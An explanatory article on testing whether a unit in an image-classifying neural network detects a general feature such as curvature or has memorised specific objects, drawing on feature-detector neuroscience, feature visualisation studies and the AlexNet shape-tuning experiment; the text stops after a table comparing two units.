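# Testing whether a neuron detects a general feature or has memorised specific objects

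## Background: two explanations of the same response

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and gives a score to each of a set of categories, such as "clock" or "teapot". Many classifiers are artificial neural networks, which consist of thousands of small computing elements called units or neurons. Researchers who want to know how such a network works often pick a single unit and look for what the images that activate it most strongly have in common. If they all contain a curve, the unit may detect curves in general, or it may have memorised a few curved objects that were common in the training photographs. The two kinds of unit can respond identically to familiar images but differ on new kinds of image, so researchers need to know which kind they have before they can rely on the description "this unit detects curves" for images nobody has tried yet. Neuroscientists met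 the same problem in living cells decades earlier, and many of the tests come from their work.

### Units, layers and receptive fields

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers. The network processes it in layers, and the units in each layer take their inputs from the layer before. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and passes the sum through a simple function to produce a single number, the unit's activation. A common function is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

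Feucht and Bau (2024) give an example in *Neuron Interpretation*. A unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Its activation is the sum of the products, 0.666. Another unit in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. The same inputs give it a sum of about −3.02, so its activation is zero.

During training, a program runs labelled photographs through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time so that the right category scores higher. Nobody specifies what a unit in a middle layer should respond to, so people have to find out afterwards.

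In a convolutional network, a unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, such as three positions by three, and the network applies the same weights at every position. One such set of weights is called a filter, and the grid of activations it produces is called a channel or feature map. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers use "neuron" for the whole map and others for a single unit, meaning one channel at one position.

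The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can influence it. With three-by-three filters moved one pixel at a time, the field is 3 pixels wide in the first layer, 5 in the second and 7 in the third. Many networks also shrink their feature maps between layers, which makes the fields grow faster. A unit a few layers up can therefore respond to something the size of a cup's rim, but not to a whole kitchen.

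### The two hypotheses

We can write an image as x(s, n), where s is the property of interest, such as the curvature of an edge, and n is everything else about the image, including colour, fill, position, line thickness and the object the edge belongs to. The unit's activation is f(x).

The unit is a general feature detector for s if

f(x(s, n)) = g(s) for every n.

The function g is the unit's tuning curve, its response plotted against s. It can be narrow. For example, a detector of tight curves may not respond to gentle ones. Real units never satisfy the equation exactly. In a weaker version, n can scale the responses up or down as long as their order over s stays the same.

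The unit is a memoriser if

f(x) = h(min d(x, tᵢ)), for i from 1 to k.

The tᵢ are k stored templates, d is a distance between images, and h decreases as the distance grows. The formula has no term for curvature, so the unit responds to curves only because its templates happen to be curved. "Stored" is meant loosely, since any templates are implicit in the weights of the unit and of the layers beneath it, and no part of the network contains a picture of a cup.

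The memorisation hypothesis depends on how the distance d is defined. If d ignores colour, a neuron that has memorised objects will pass every colour test, so passing one is not evidence against memorisation. If d ignores everything except curvature, the second formula reduces to the first. The hypothesis is meaningful only if close variants of a familiar object count as near and an unfamiliar shape with the same curvature counts as far.

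### A small example

Suppose two numbers describe every object. The curvature s runs from 0 (straight) to 1 (fully curved), and n is the thickness of the band that forms the shape. The curvature unit's response is s. The template unit has three templates, a cup rim, a clock frame and a tyre. The distance between an object and a template is the difference in s plus the difference in n. The template unit's response is 1 minus the distance to the nearest template, or zero if that is negative.

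| Object | s | n | Curvature unit | Distance to nearest template | Template unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cup rim | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock frame | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tyre | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ruler | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shelf edge | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plank | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Croissant (new) | 1 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The first six objects are familiar, and on those the two units agree perfectly. Only the croissant separates them.

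A tuning curve doesn't necessarily distinguish the two units. If an experimenter gradually straightens the clock frame while holding its thickness at 2, the distance to the nearest template is 1 − s, so the template unit's response is s, exactly like the curvature unit's. Measuring this curve at a thousand points would not show which unit was which. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to move the thickness n away from its familiar values, though not far. A fully curved band of thickness 3, halfway between the clock frame and the tyre, already gives 1 in the curvature unit and 0 in the template unit. At thickness 4.5 the template unit gives 0.5, which an experimenter could easily mistake for the response of a slightly imprecise curve detector.

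### Cases in between

Many possible units fit neither explanation well. For example, round objects in photographs often have smooth shading near their edges, so a unit that responds to smooth shading will look like a curve unit on photographs but will not respond to a curve drawn in plain black ink. This unit has not memorised specific objects and it generalises well, but it detects shading rather than curvature.

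Mollon (1977), in *The Feature Detector*, discusses a possible example of this from the brain. In 1972 Gross and colleagues described a cell in a macaque's temporal cortex that responded best to the cut-out silhouette of a monkey's hand. Mollon observes that the silhouette looks very like a regular grating, a pattern of parallel stripes, and that physiologists had more recently found strong responses to gratings in primary visual areas. Perhaps the cell responded to the fingers only because they formed stripes.

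Other units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. A unit might respond to curves of every kind and also to dog snouts. The description "it detects curves" would then be true and general but incomplete, and no experiment that uses only curves would reveal the response to snouts. Feucht and Bau report a parallel from language models, where Wes Gurnee and coauthors found neurons in early layers that activate for several different rare word sequences.

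A template unit with many templates can be hard to tell from a curvature unit within the range of thicknesses its templates cover. If the template unit above had a fully curved template at every thickness from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 (101 templates), no thickness in that range would be more than 0.05 from a template, so its response to a full curve would never drop below 0.95. By its formula the unit would still be a memoriser, and a band of thickness 12 would still distinguish it from a curvature unit.

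The number of templates needed for this kind of coverage grows quickly as nuisance factors are added. With two more factors at the same spacing, the grid needs 101³ templates, or about a million. A unit with a few thousand incoming weights has no obvious way to store a million independent templates, even with help from the layers below. If it responds correctly over the whole grid, it is probably computing something more compact than a list of templates, which it seems fair to call a rule.

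### Memorising cups and memorising photographs

"Memorising" can mean storing individual training images, so that a unit responds to one photograph of a cup but only weakly to a new photograph of a similar cup. It can also mean storing a type of object, so that the unit responds to cups, including ones that weren't in the training set, but not to other objects with the same curvature.

The standard check in machine learning is to keep some photographs out of training and test whether the network still performs well on them. This can reveal whether the network has memorised individual photographs, but it is nearly useless for detecting whether it has memorised cups, because the new photographs also contain cups. To detect that, an experimenter needs to test the network on a kind of shape that never appeared in training.

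A unit that stores cups counts as a memoriser only if the claim is that it detects curvature. It may still be an excellent cup detector and tolerate a great deal of variation. Feucht and Bau describe an extreme example from a 2005 study by Quiroga and colleagues, which reported a cell in the hippocampus that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry as Catwoman, to drawings of her and to her written name, but not to other famous actors. Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the study, has since come to doubt this line of work. If the description is right, the cell's response depends on almost no visual detail but is still specific to a single familiar person.

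### Where the feature detector came from

The idea that a single cell might detect a feature developed from studies of the frog. Mollon credits the physiologist Horace Barlow with the first report, in 1953, of cells in the frog's retina that were especially sensitive to a small object moving within their receptive field. Barlow noted that they could serve the frog well as "fly detectors". Physiologists later found cells with the same properties in the retinas of many other vertebrates, including primates. The response was real, but the name linked it too closely to what frogs eat.

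Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, took the search further. They recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while using magnets to move small objects across the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of its eye. For each fibre, they looked for the most exciting stimulus, and then separated s from n by looking for the aspect of that stimulus "such that variations in everything else cause little change in ...".

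They thought the "net convexity detector" was the most remarkable of the four types of fibre they found. It responded well when they moved a dark square through its receptive field with a corner in front, but not at all with an edge in front. The response grew with the curvature of the object's boundary, and cutting the light about 300-fold made little difference. The response also depended on motion. A fly-sized object moving over a colour photograph of grass and flowers produced an excellent response, but the fibre did not respond when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

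Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". So the same fibres had two names, one for a geometric property and one for a familiar object, and neither quite fits the results. They wrote that the matter would be hard to settle by measurement, because isolating curvature alone would require testing at least every configuration of three spots, moving in many different ways. They considered this hardly possible and proposed studying the cells that send input to the fibres instead.

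In a 1964 paper on the rabbit's retina, Barlow, Hill and Levick largely agreed with Lettvin's group but added that "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units" (reprinted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists*, 2014). Barlow (1969) used a more neutral term, "trigger features", with movement in a particular direction as an example.

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from 303 cells while projecting patterns of light onto a screen in front of anaesthetised cats. They classed 233 of the cells as "simple". Many of these responded to a slit of light at one orientation and one place, and turning the slit by 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it. The other 70 were "complex". One of them needed a horizontal slit, but the slit could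 lie almost anywhere within a field three degrees across. For that cell, orientation is s and position belongs to n. A simple cell depends on position too, but that doesn't make it a memoriser. It detects a narrower feature, an edge or bar of a given orientation in a given place.

By the 1970s researchers had reported many feature detectors, and Mollon warned that an experimenter can never know that the stimuli tried so far are the only ones that would drive a cell. Research on the squirrel monkey's auditory cortex had already provided an example. In 1971 Funkenstein and colleagues reported that some cells there responded to only one class of the monkey's calls. Two years later Newman and Wollberg studied the area more thoroughly and found that a given cell would usually respond to more than one.

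## What a neuron's strongest images suggest and what they hide

Physiologists can show a living cell only as many stimuli as a recording session allows. A researcher can run more than a million photographs through an artificial network, record one unit's activation for each, and sort the photographs by activation. A hypothesis about a unit usually starts from the images that activate it most.

### Ranking photographs and optimising an image

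Researchers usually take the images from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Many of the networks they study were trained on the same photographs. A channel produces a map of activations for each photograph, which the researcher has to reduce to one score. Some take the average, which favours photographs that the feature fills, so a photograph with one perfect curve in a corner can rank below one full of mediocre curves. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes a common practice of looking at only the nine highest-scoring images. If all nine contain something round, the researcher hypothesises that the channel detects curves.

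Feature visualisation makes an image instead of searching for one. The goal is the image x* that gives the highest activation a(x):

x* = argmax a(x), over all images x.

The program starts from random noise and repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ.

For each pixel, the derivative gives how much a slight change in the pixel would change the activation, and ε sets the size of the step. The method is much like training a network, except that it changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed.

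On its own, this often produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing to a person. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty R(x) for unnatural images:

x* = argmax (a(x) − R(x)).

R might be the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. Some programs also shift or rotate the image slightly before each step, or search only among images that a second network can generate. These measures make the pictures readable, but the result then depends on the penalty as well as on the unit. Nguyen and colleagues describe images optimised for the category "bell pepper", which often show several scattered pieces of pepper. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin. It may also have learned what a whole pepper looks like, while changing pixels one by one makes it easier to add another patch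 of skin than to build a whole pepper.

### Why both kinds of unit give the same pictures

In the earlier example, the cup rim, the clock frame and the tyre are the strongest images for both the curvature unit and the template unit.

Optimisation does little better. Suppose an optimisation program starts from a half-curved band (s = 0.5) of thickness 1.2, which produces an activation of 0.5 in the curvature unit and 0.3 in the template unit. For the curvature unit, the program raises s to 1 and leaves the thickness at 1.2, because thickness doesn't affect the activation. For the template unit, it raises s to 1 and reduces the thickness to 1, that of the cup rim. The two resulting pictures show full curves of thickness 1.2 and 1, and nobody would guess from them that one of the units had memorised three objects. A program could instead try to reach full activation at many different thicknesses,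 but searching for invariances is a different experiment from making one strong image.

A fully curved image with a low activation, like the croissant, would be evidence of memorisation. Ranking images by activation puts such an image near the bottom, among hundreds of thousands that nobody looks at.

Real photographs add another difficulty, because many properties occur together. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, it doesn't show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. The top images of one curve unit in a network called InceptionV1 include many clocks, which are round but also have numerals and hands. Ranking new photographs from the same source doesn't help much, and it can't show how the unit responds to a shape missing from the collection.

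The top images also cover only a tiny part of the unit's range. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a method for describing units automatically, examines random samples from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of images for the most interpretable units in two networks. The descriptions fitted the top 0.1% well, but images from the top 1% and 5% began to show things only slightly related to the description. Descriptions of simple properties such as colour held up better than descriptions of objects.

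The collection may well have run out of examples, as the researchers suggest. In ImageNet a single category makes up about 0.1% of the photographs, so even a perfect detector of one category would have other images in the rest of its top 1%. Even if this is the explanation, the researcher's description covers only about one photograph in a thousand.

### What people learn from the images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much people can predict from such images. They showed participants reference images that activate a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly or very weakly. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the range, and chose the one they thought would activate the channel strongly. The first experiment had 10 participants, and the second,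 which replicated its findings, had 23.

In the first experiment, people chose correctly 82% of the time when the reference images were feature visualisations and 92% of the time when they were natural photographs, which had been meant only as a baseline. Guessing would give 50%. People also took about 3.7 seconds less per correct answer with photographs. In the second experiment, experts did no better than lay people, and with a single reference image the scores fell to 65% for visualisations and 73% for photographs.

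These scores are high, but participants can choose correctly without knowing why the unit responds. A participant who thinks a unit responds to clocks and one who thinks it responds to curves will both choose the photograph of a clock.

Supporters of feature visualisation have argued that an optimised image should contain only what causes the activation, whereas photographs of dogs, for example, nearly always contain both eyes and faces. If so, people who have seen visualisations should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph affects the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with 323 online crowd workers and two experts, who were the paper's first authors.

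For each trial, they took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding part of it. In one copy the patch sat where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy that would still activate the unit more. The experiment covered 18 units from nine layers of InceptionV1, counting a whole channel as one unit, and each crowd worker saw only one type of reference image:

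| Reference images | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 67% |
| Natural photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Visualisations raised accuracy by about seven points over no references, and photographs did just as well. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, since the two experts scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. Simple rules that ignore the unit also came close. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose patch hides the more uniform region.

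Each side of the patch was 40% of the image's width, though, so it would often hide a dog's eye and much of the face together. The experiment shows that people learned little about causes at that scale, but it can't show whether they could have told the eye from the face with a smaller patch.

### Larger models and less extreme images

Researchers had some reason to hope that units would become easier to understand as networks grew, because with more units there is less need for one unit to respond to several unrelated features. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks on the task that Borowski and colleagues had used. The smallest, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), had 6.8 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and the largest had 89 million. Some had trained on about a million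 images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 passed the quality checks.

People scored about 80% on all nine networks when they had natural photographs as references. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Visualisations helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers tried both.

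They then repeated the experiment on two of the networks with less extreme test photographs, keeping the same reference images. Accuracy dropped sharply when the test photographs came from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th. On this harder task, accuracy was close to chance when the reference images were visualisations.

The researchers found that activations tapered off smoothly with no second peak, which suggests that the strongest images don't form a separate cluster. If they did, the test would be unfair, because people would learn about one behaviour and face questions about another. I therefore take the drop seriously. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, but people who had studied the strongest images still had much more trouble with photographs at that level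 than with the strongest ones.

A low score isn't evidence of memorisation, because a unit may compute a simple property that people find hard to spot, and a unit that has memorised clocks could be one of the easiest to recognise.

### A language model as the judge

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) replaced the crowd workers with GPT-5.4, a language model that can also process images. They studied vision networks with up to about 5 billion parameters and were especially interested in "Rosetta neurons", which have a close counterpart in an independently trained network. Two neurons count as counterparts if each is the unit in its own network whose activations correlate best with the other's over a large set of images.

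For each unit, GPT-5.4 received the 20 strongest images with heat maps of where the unit was active, and judged whether a single visual feature explained them all. As networks grew, the share of units that passed rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the other units.

This may help explain why the 2023 experiment found no improvement with scale. The number of Rosetta neurons grows roughly as the number of units to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has only about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so they make up a smaller share of a random sample from the larger network. The two studies used different networks and different judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

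Dravid and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.4 could use a unit's strongest images to predict which other images activate it. In each of five runs, they took 100 random units from one network. For each unit, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 strongest images, then ten new ones in random order, five that came next in the ranking and five from the weaker half. GPT-5.4 classified 79.2% of the new images correctly, against 50% for guessing. It missed about 30% of the activating images, but 86.5% of those it picked as activating were correct.

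So the descriptions do contain information about a unit's strongest images, but the check would not detect a unit that had memorised specific objects. All the images came from a set of 50,000 that a generative model had generated from ImageNet's category labels, with 50 per category. If a unit had memorised one category, images 21 to 25 would probably show the same kind of object as the first 20, and GPT-5.4 would predict them correctly. The other five images came from the weaker half, so the check also included no images between the top 25 and the middle of the range.

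The question put to GPT-5.4 has a similar gap. It allows the single feature to be an object category or a low-level property such as curved edges, so a clock unit and a curve unit can both pass. A unit with templates for cup rims, clock frames and tyres might also pass as a detector of "curved edges". Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that such verdicts depend on the level of description. A unit that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the category is mammals and two if the categories are species.

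### Features that suppress a neuron

We usually learn little from the images ranked lowest for an artificial unit with ReLU, because ReLU turns every negative sum into zero. Many neurons in the visual cortex, however, fire steadily while the animal looks at a plain grey screen, so images can lower their firing rate as well as raise it.

In 2026 neuroscientists reported that many neurons in the macaque's V1 (the primary visual cortex) and V4 (an intermediate visual area) have "dual-feature selectivity", meaning that one feature raises a neuron's firing rate and a different feature lowers it below the baseline. The researchers used digital twins, which are artificial networks trained on a real neuron's recorded responses to thousands of images to predict its firing. A twin can process 1.2 million photographs, far more than a monkey could look at during a recording.

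For these neurons, the weakest images resembled one another about as closely as the strongest images did, but they shared a different feature. For example, a V4 neuron might respond strongly to a concave curve but fall below its baseline for a texture of green dots. The researchers saw no consistent relation between the two features, so they could not infer the suppressing feature from the strongest images. The findings rest partly on the twins' predictions, but recordings supported them. Test photographs with the lowest predicted responses tended to push the real neurons below their baseline.

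In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used twins of 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons to test descriptions of both ends of the ranking. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, captioned each neuron's 15 strongest and 15 weakest photographs and condensed each set of captions into a short hypothesis. An image generator then made new pictures from each hypothesis, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

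In V4, pictures of the exciting feature drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Pictures of the suppressing feature pushed 97.6% of neurons below the 5th percentile. Random images reached these levels for only about 10% of neurons. In V1, descriptions of the exciting feature worked about as well, but descriptions of the suppressing feature worked for only 56% of neurons, perhaps because fine visual detail is hard to put into words.

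Drawing new pictures is a more demanding test than predicting the next five images in a ranking, but it doesn't remove the problem of properties that occur together. As Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2023, the strongest photographs for a unit that responds to feathers would probably show birds. A description based on those photographs would probably mention birds, so the new pictures would have beaks and wings as well as feathers. The unit would respond to the feathers, and the description would pass the test.

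Suppression can also make a general detector look like a memoriser. Suppose concave curves excite a neuron and green dots suppress it. An experimenter who has seen only its strongest images tries an unfamiliar curved shape with a green dotted surface, and the neuron barely fires. The experimenter would probably conclude that it responds only to familiar objects, even though it might have fired strongly to the same shape in plain grey.

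## Drawing shapes with known properties and measuring the response

In a photograph, curvature always comes with colour, texture and the rest of an object. Experimenters who draw their own stimuli can control what appears with it. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, did this with AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network that was the first of its kind to make large gains in object recognition. They showed it a set of simple shapes from experiments on monkeys and studied each unit as a physiologist would study a cell. AlexNet is old, but the experiment includes every step of a synthetic test, and the paper describes enough individual units to show where such a test can go wrong.

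### Choosing the property and its range

The shapes come from Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*. They suspected that many V4 cells respond to the curvature of an object's boundary at a particular place, such as a sharp point at the lower left. The property s therefore consists of curvature and angular position, which is the direction of that piece of boundary from the object's centre (0° is right, 90° is up and 180° is left). The rest of the outline belongs to n.

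To vary the rest of the outline, they combined sharp convex corners, medium and broad convex curves, and medium and broad concave curves in every way their geometrical rules allowed. Apart from two plain discs, each shape had two, three or four projections, at least 90° apart. The set includes teardrops, crescents, triangles and four-pointed stars, most of them at several rotations. A sharp point at the lower left appears in many otherwise dissimilar shapes. A cell that detects such points should respond to all of these shapes, while a cell that has memorised one teardrop should not.

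Curvature needs a suitable scale, because a perfect corner has infinite curvature. Pasupathy and Connor converted the raw curvature c, in radians per receptive-field radius, to

c′ = 2 / (1 + e^(−0.125c)) − 1.

The value of c′ is 0 for a straight edge, 1 for a convex corner and −1 for a concave corner. Raising c from 8 to 16 increases c′ from 0.46 to 0.76, but raising it from 40 to 80 increases c′ by only about 0.01. This makes sense because curves that tight already look like corners.

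Their shapes covered curvatures from −0.31 to 1. They left out sharp concave corners, partly to keep the set small and partly because earlier recordings had shown that V4 favours convex features. Some cells' fitted preferences fell below −0.31. These fits show only that the responses were still rising at the edge of the tested range, so they don't establish which curvature those cells preferred.

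The set also confounded a point's position with its direction. A point at the upper right of a shape nearly always pointed towards the upper right, so a cell tuned to direction would look like one tuned to position. Pasupathy and Connor drew extra teardrops in which the two varied separately and tested them on 29 cells that responded best to sharp points. Position predicted the responses better than the point's sideways offset in 20 of the 29, and most of these cells still responded best to a similar position as the direction changed.

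### Rendering the shapes and fitting them inside the receptive field

Pospisil and colleagues used 51 shapes at up to eight rotations each, which gave 362 different images. A disc looks the same at every rotation, so it needs only one. They drew each shape in white on a black background of 227 by 227 pixels, the size of AlexNet's input. Dimmer shapes gave similar results, because AlexNet normalises its activations in the early layers. But the researchers assumed that black shapes on white would have revealed more units that prefer dark objects. They filled in all the shapes, and a unit may respond quite differently to outlines of the same shapes.

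The largest disc was 32 pixels wide, but the receptive fields in AlexNet's first convolutional layer, Conv1, are only 11 pixels wide. When a shape is too big for a unit's field, the unit receives only part of the outline, so the shape's recorded curvature and position no longer describe the unit's input. The researchers therefore left Conv1 out of their main comparisons. From Conv2 onwards, the fields are large enough to hold the shapes at different positions.

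A fixed size makes it easy to compare layers, but a shape that nearly fills a receptive field in Conv2 covers only a small part of one in Conv5, where fields are up to 163 pixels wide. Physiologists usually scale the stimuli to the field instead. Pasupathy and Connor sized their shapes so that the outermost edges reached three-quarters of the way from the centre of the field to its border. They estimated the field's size from its distance from the centre of gaze.

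In *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same family of shapes on a digital twin of V4. They fitted an elliptical bell curve to each unit's receptive field, centred each shape on the curve, and scaled the shape so that its longer side was three times the curve's average standard deviation. This matches the stimuli to each unit's receptive field, but it also makes the small disc and the large disc the same image.

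### Recording the responses

AlexNet has more than 1.5 million units, but most are copies of one another at different positions. Pospisil and colleagues therefore needed only the unit at the centre of each convolutional map, plus all the units in the last three layers, where every unit receives input from the whole layer below. That left 22,096 distinct units and about eight million responses. They needed to show each shape only once because the network always gives the same response to the same image. Pasupathy and Connor showed their monkeys each shape three to five times and still estimated that noise accounted for about 42% of the variance in a cell's responses.

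About 13% of AlexNet's units output zero for every shape, and another 7% responded to exactly one stimulus, meaning one shape at one rotation.

A unit that responds to only one of 362 shapes may still detect a general feature. For example, the sum it computes before its ReLU might rank all 362 shapes by how pointed they are, with only the most pointed shape exceeding a high ReLU threshold. An experimenter could check for this by reading the sums before the ReLU, or by drawing small variations on the shape that activates the unit.

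The researchers excluded these units, using kurtosis to measure sparseness. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a response's deviation from the mean, divided by the standard deviation to the fourth power. V4 cells ranged from 2.9 to 42, whereas a single nonzero response among 362 gives a kurtosis of 360. Excluding these units was sensible for a search for V4-like units, but the paper's tuning results therefore leave out the units that most resemble memorisers.

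### Fitting the angular position and curvature model

For each remaining unit, the researchers fitted the angular position and curvature (APC) model that Pasupathy and Connor had introduced. The model starts from a list of boundary elements and does not use the pixels. If element j of shape i has curvature cᵢⱼ and angular position aᵢⱼ, the predicted response to the shape is

Rᵢ = k · maxⱼ [exp(−(cᵢⱼ − μc)² / 2σc²) · exp(−(aᵢⱼ − μa)² / 2σa²)].

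The two exponentials are Gaussian (bell-shaped) tuning curves. The unit's preferred curvature is μc, and σc sets how quickly the response falls as an element's curvature moves away from it. μa and σa do the same for angular position. Because the model multiplies the two curves, an element must have roughly the right curvature and be in roughly the right place for the model to predict a strong response. The model takes the maximum over a shape's elements, so only the best match counts, and k scales the prediction to the size of the unit's responses.

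For example, unit 113 in Conv2 (Conv2-113) had a preferred curvature of 1.0 with a width of 0.39, and a preferred position of 135° with a width of 23°. In other words, it seemed to prefer a sharp point at the upper left. With k set to 1, the formula gives these values for single elements:

| Boundary element | Curvature | Position | Predicted response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp point, upper left | 1.0 | 135° | 1.00 |
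| Medium convex curve, upper left | 0.75 | 135° | 0.81 |
| Sharp point, left | 1.0 | 180° | 0.15 |
| Concave curve, upper left | −0.31 | 135° | below 0.01 |

The researchers tried 16 values of each of the four tuning parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the combination whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses. For Conv2-113, the correlation coefficient r was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means no linear relation.

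The model has no term for the rest of the outline, so it is a version of the general-detector equation, f(x(s, n)) = g(s), and r measures how closely that equation holds across the set. At r = 0.78, the model accounts for about 61% of the variance. The remaining 39% could be due to the rest of the outline.

Many AlexNet units fitted well. From Conv2 upwards, the median r in each layer was somewhat higher than in the 109 V4 cells from 2001, although the best V4 cell had a higher r than any AlexNet unit. Once the researchers corrected for noise in the recordings, V4's median was higher than any layer's.

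### Checking that the fit means something

A flexible model can fit almost any data, so the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the 362 shapes and fitted the model again. After shuffling, 99% of units had an r below 0.07, whereas 99% had an r above 0.07 with the responses in their true order.

The threshold of 0.07 is oddly low. The correlation between 362 shuffled responses and any fixed prediction varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a single arbitrary model would exceed 0.07 about 9% of the time. The best of 65,536 models should exceed it far more often. Perhaps the published figure is r², which would put the threshold at r = 0.26. Either way, the real responses fit much better than the shuffled ones.

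The second control was an untrained copy of AlexNet with random weights. About 14% of its units had an r above 0.5, though none reached the highest values in the trained network. I think this is the more informative control, because it shows that units can pass 0.5 without having learned anything about curves or memorised any objects. An r of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that training has produced a curvature detector.

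Pasupathy and Connor had used two other checks on their V4 cells. They fitted an extended model, which also included the curvature of neighbouring elements, to two-thirds of the shapes and used it to predict responses to the rest. The median correlation was 0.61 on the fitted shapes and 0.48 on the others, so the tuning carried over to new combinations of familiar elements.

They also fitted rival models to the same responses. A model based on the orientation of a shape's flatter edges had a median r of 0.21, against 0.46 for the basic curvature model. Models based on the direction in which the whole shape was elongated reached 0.24 to 0.29. Shuffling can't replace this comparison, because a unit that responds to orientation will also produce orderly responses that shuffling destroys.

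### Moving the shapes

If a unit detects a point at the upper left of an object, it should still respond more strongly to objects with such a point when the objects move a little. The experimenter can test this by presenting all the shapes at the centre of the receptive field and again at another position, then correlating the two sets of responses. Plotting the correlation against the distance between the two positions gives the position-correlation function.

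The size of the response can be misleading here. Suppose a unit gives 9, 5 and 1 to three shapes at the centre:

| Position of the shapes | Shape A | Shape B | Shape C | Overall response | Correlation with centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre | 9 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Shifted, unit X | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| Shifted, unit Y | 7 | 1 | 7 | 96% | 0 |

A unit's overall response is the square root of the sum of its squared responses, the measure that Pospisil and colleagues used for AlexNet. Unit X's overall response halves after the shift, but its preferences stay the same, so it has tuning invariance. Unit Y responds almost as strongly as before, but its preferences at the centre don't predict its preferences after the shift.

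Conv2-113 behaved like unit Y. When the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but the correlation between its responses there and at the centre was near zero. An experimenter who moved only one shape that the unit responded to strongly, or who averaged over all the shapes, could easily have missed the change.

To summarise a unit's behaviour over many positions, they defined

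TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) SD(pⱼ),

where pᵢ is the list of responses at position i and the sums run over all pairs of different positions. TI (translation invariance) is 1 if moving the shapes only scales the responses up or down, and 0 if the responses at different positions are uncorrelated. A simple average of correlations would give positions with feeble responses as much weight as any others, whereas TI gives more weight to positions where the responses vary strongly between shapes.

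TI rose steeply through the network, but only the four deepest layers, from Conv5 onwards, had medians close to or above that of 39 V4 cells from another experiment. TI was much lower in the untrained network. Conv2-113 had a TI of 0.70, even though its correlation at 13 pixels was near zero. This is because TI covers only positions where every shape lies wholly inside the receptive field, and it is raised by nearby positions, where the responses still agree.

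### What photographs revealed about the same units

The researchers then took the ten units in each layer that best combined a high r with a high TI, ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each unit responded to them, and looked at the top and bottom ten photographs for each unit. They did the same for Conv2-113. They also traced units' activations back through the network to the parts of the image that contributed most.

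The photographs that produced the strongest responses in Conv2-113 contained lines at one orientation, and those that produced the weakest contained texture running roughly at right angles to it. The unit had responded to pointed shapes because their long sides happened to run in its preferred direction, so it didn't need an object with a point at the upper left. The name "sharp convexity at the upper left" was therefore wrong, even though the r of 0.78 was real. Fitting an orientation model as well might have exposed the mistake without any photographs.

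Two other units bear more directly on memorisation. The drawn shapes gave them very similar descriptions:

| | Conv3-334 | Conv4-203 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Preferred curvature (width) | 0.2 (0.12) | 0.2 (0.16) |
| Width in angular position | 171° | 171° |
| TI | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Strongest photographs | Many kinds of circular object | Mostly vehicle wheels |

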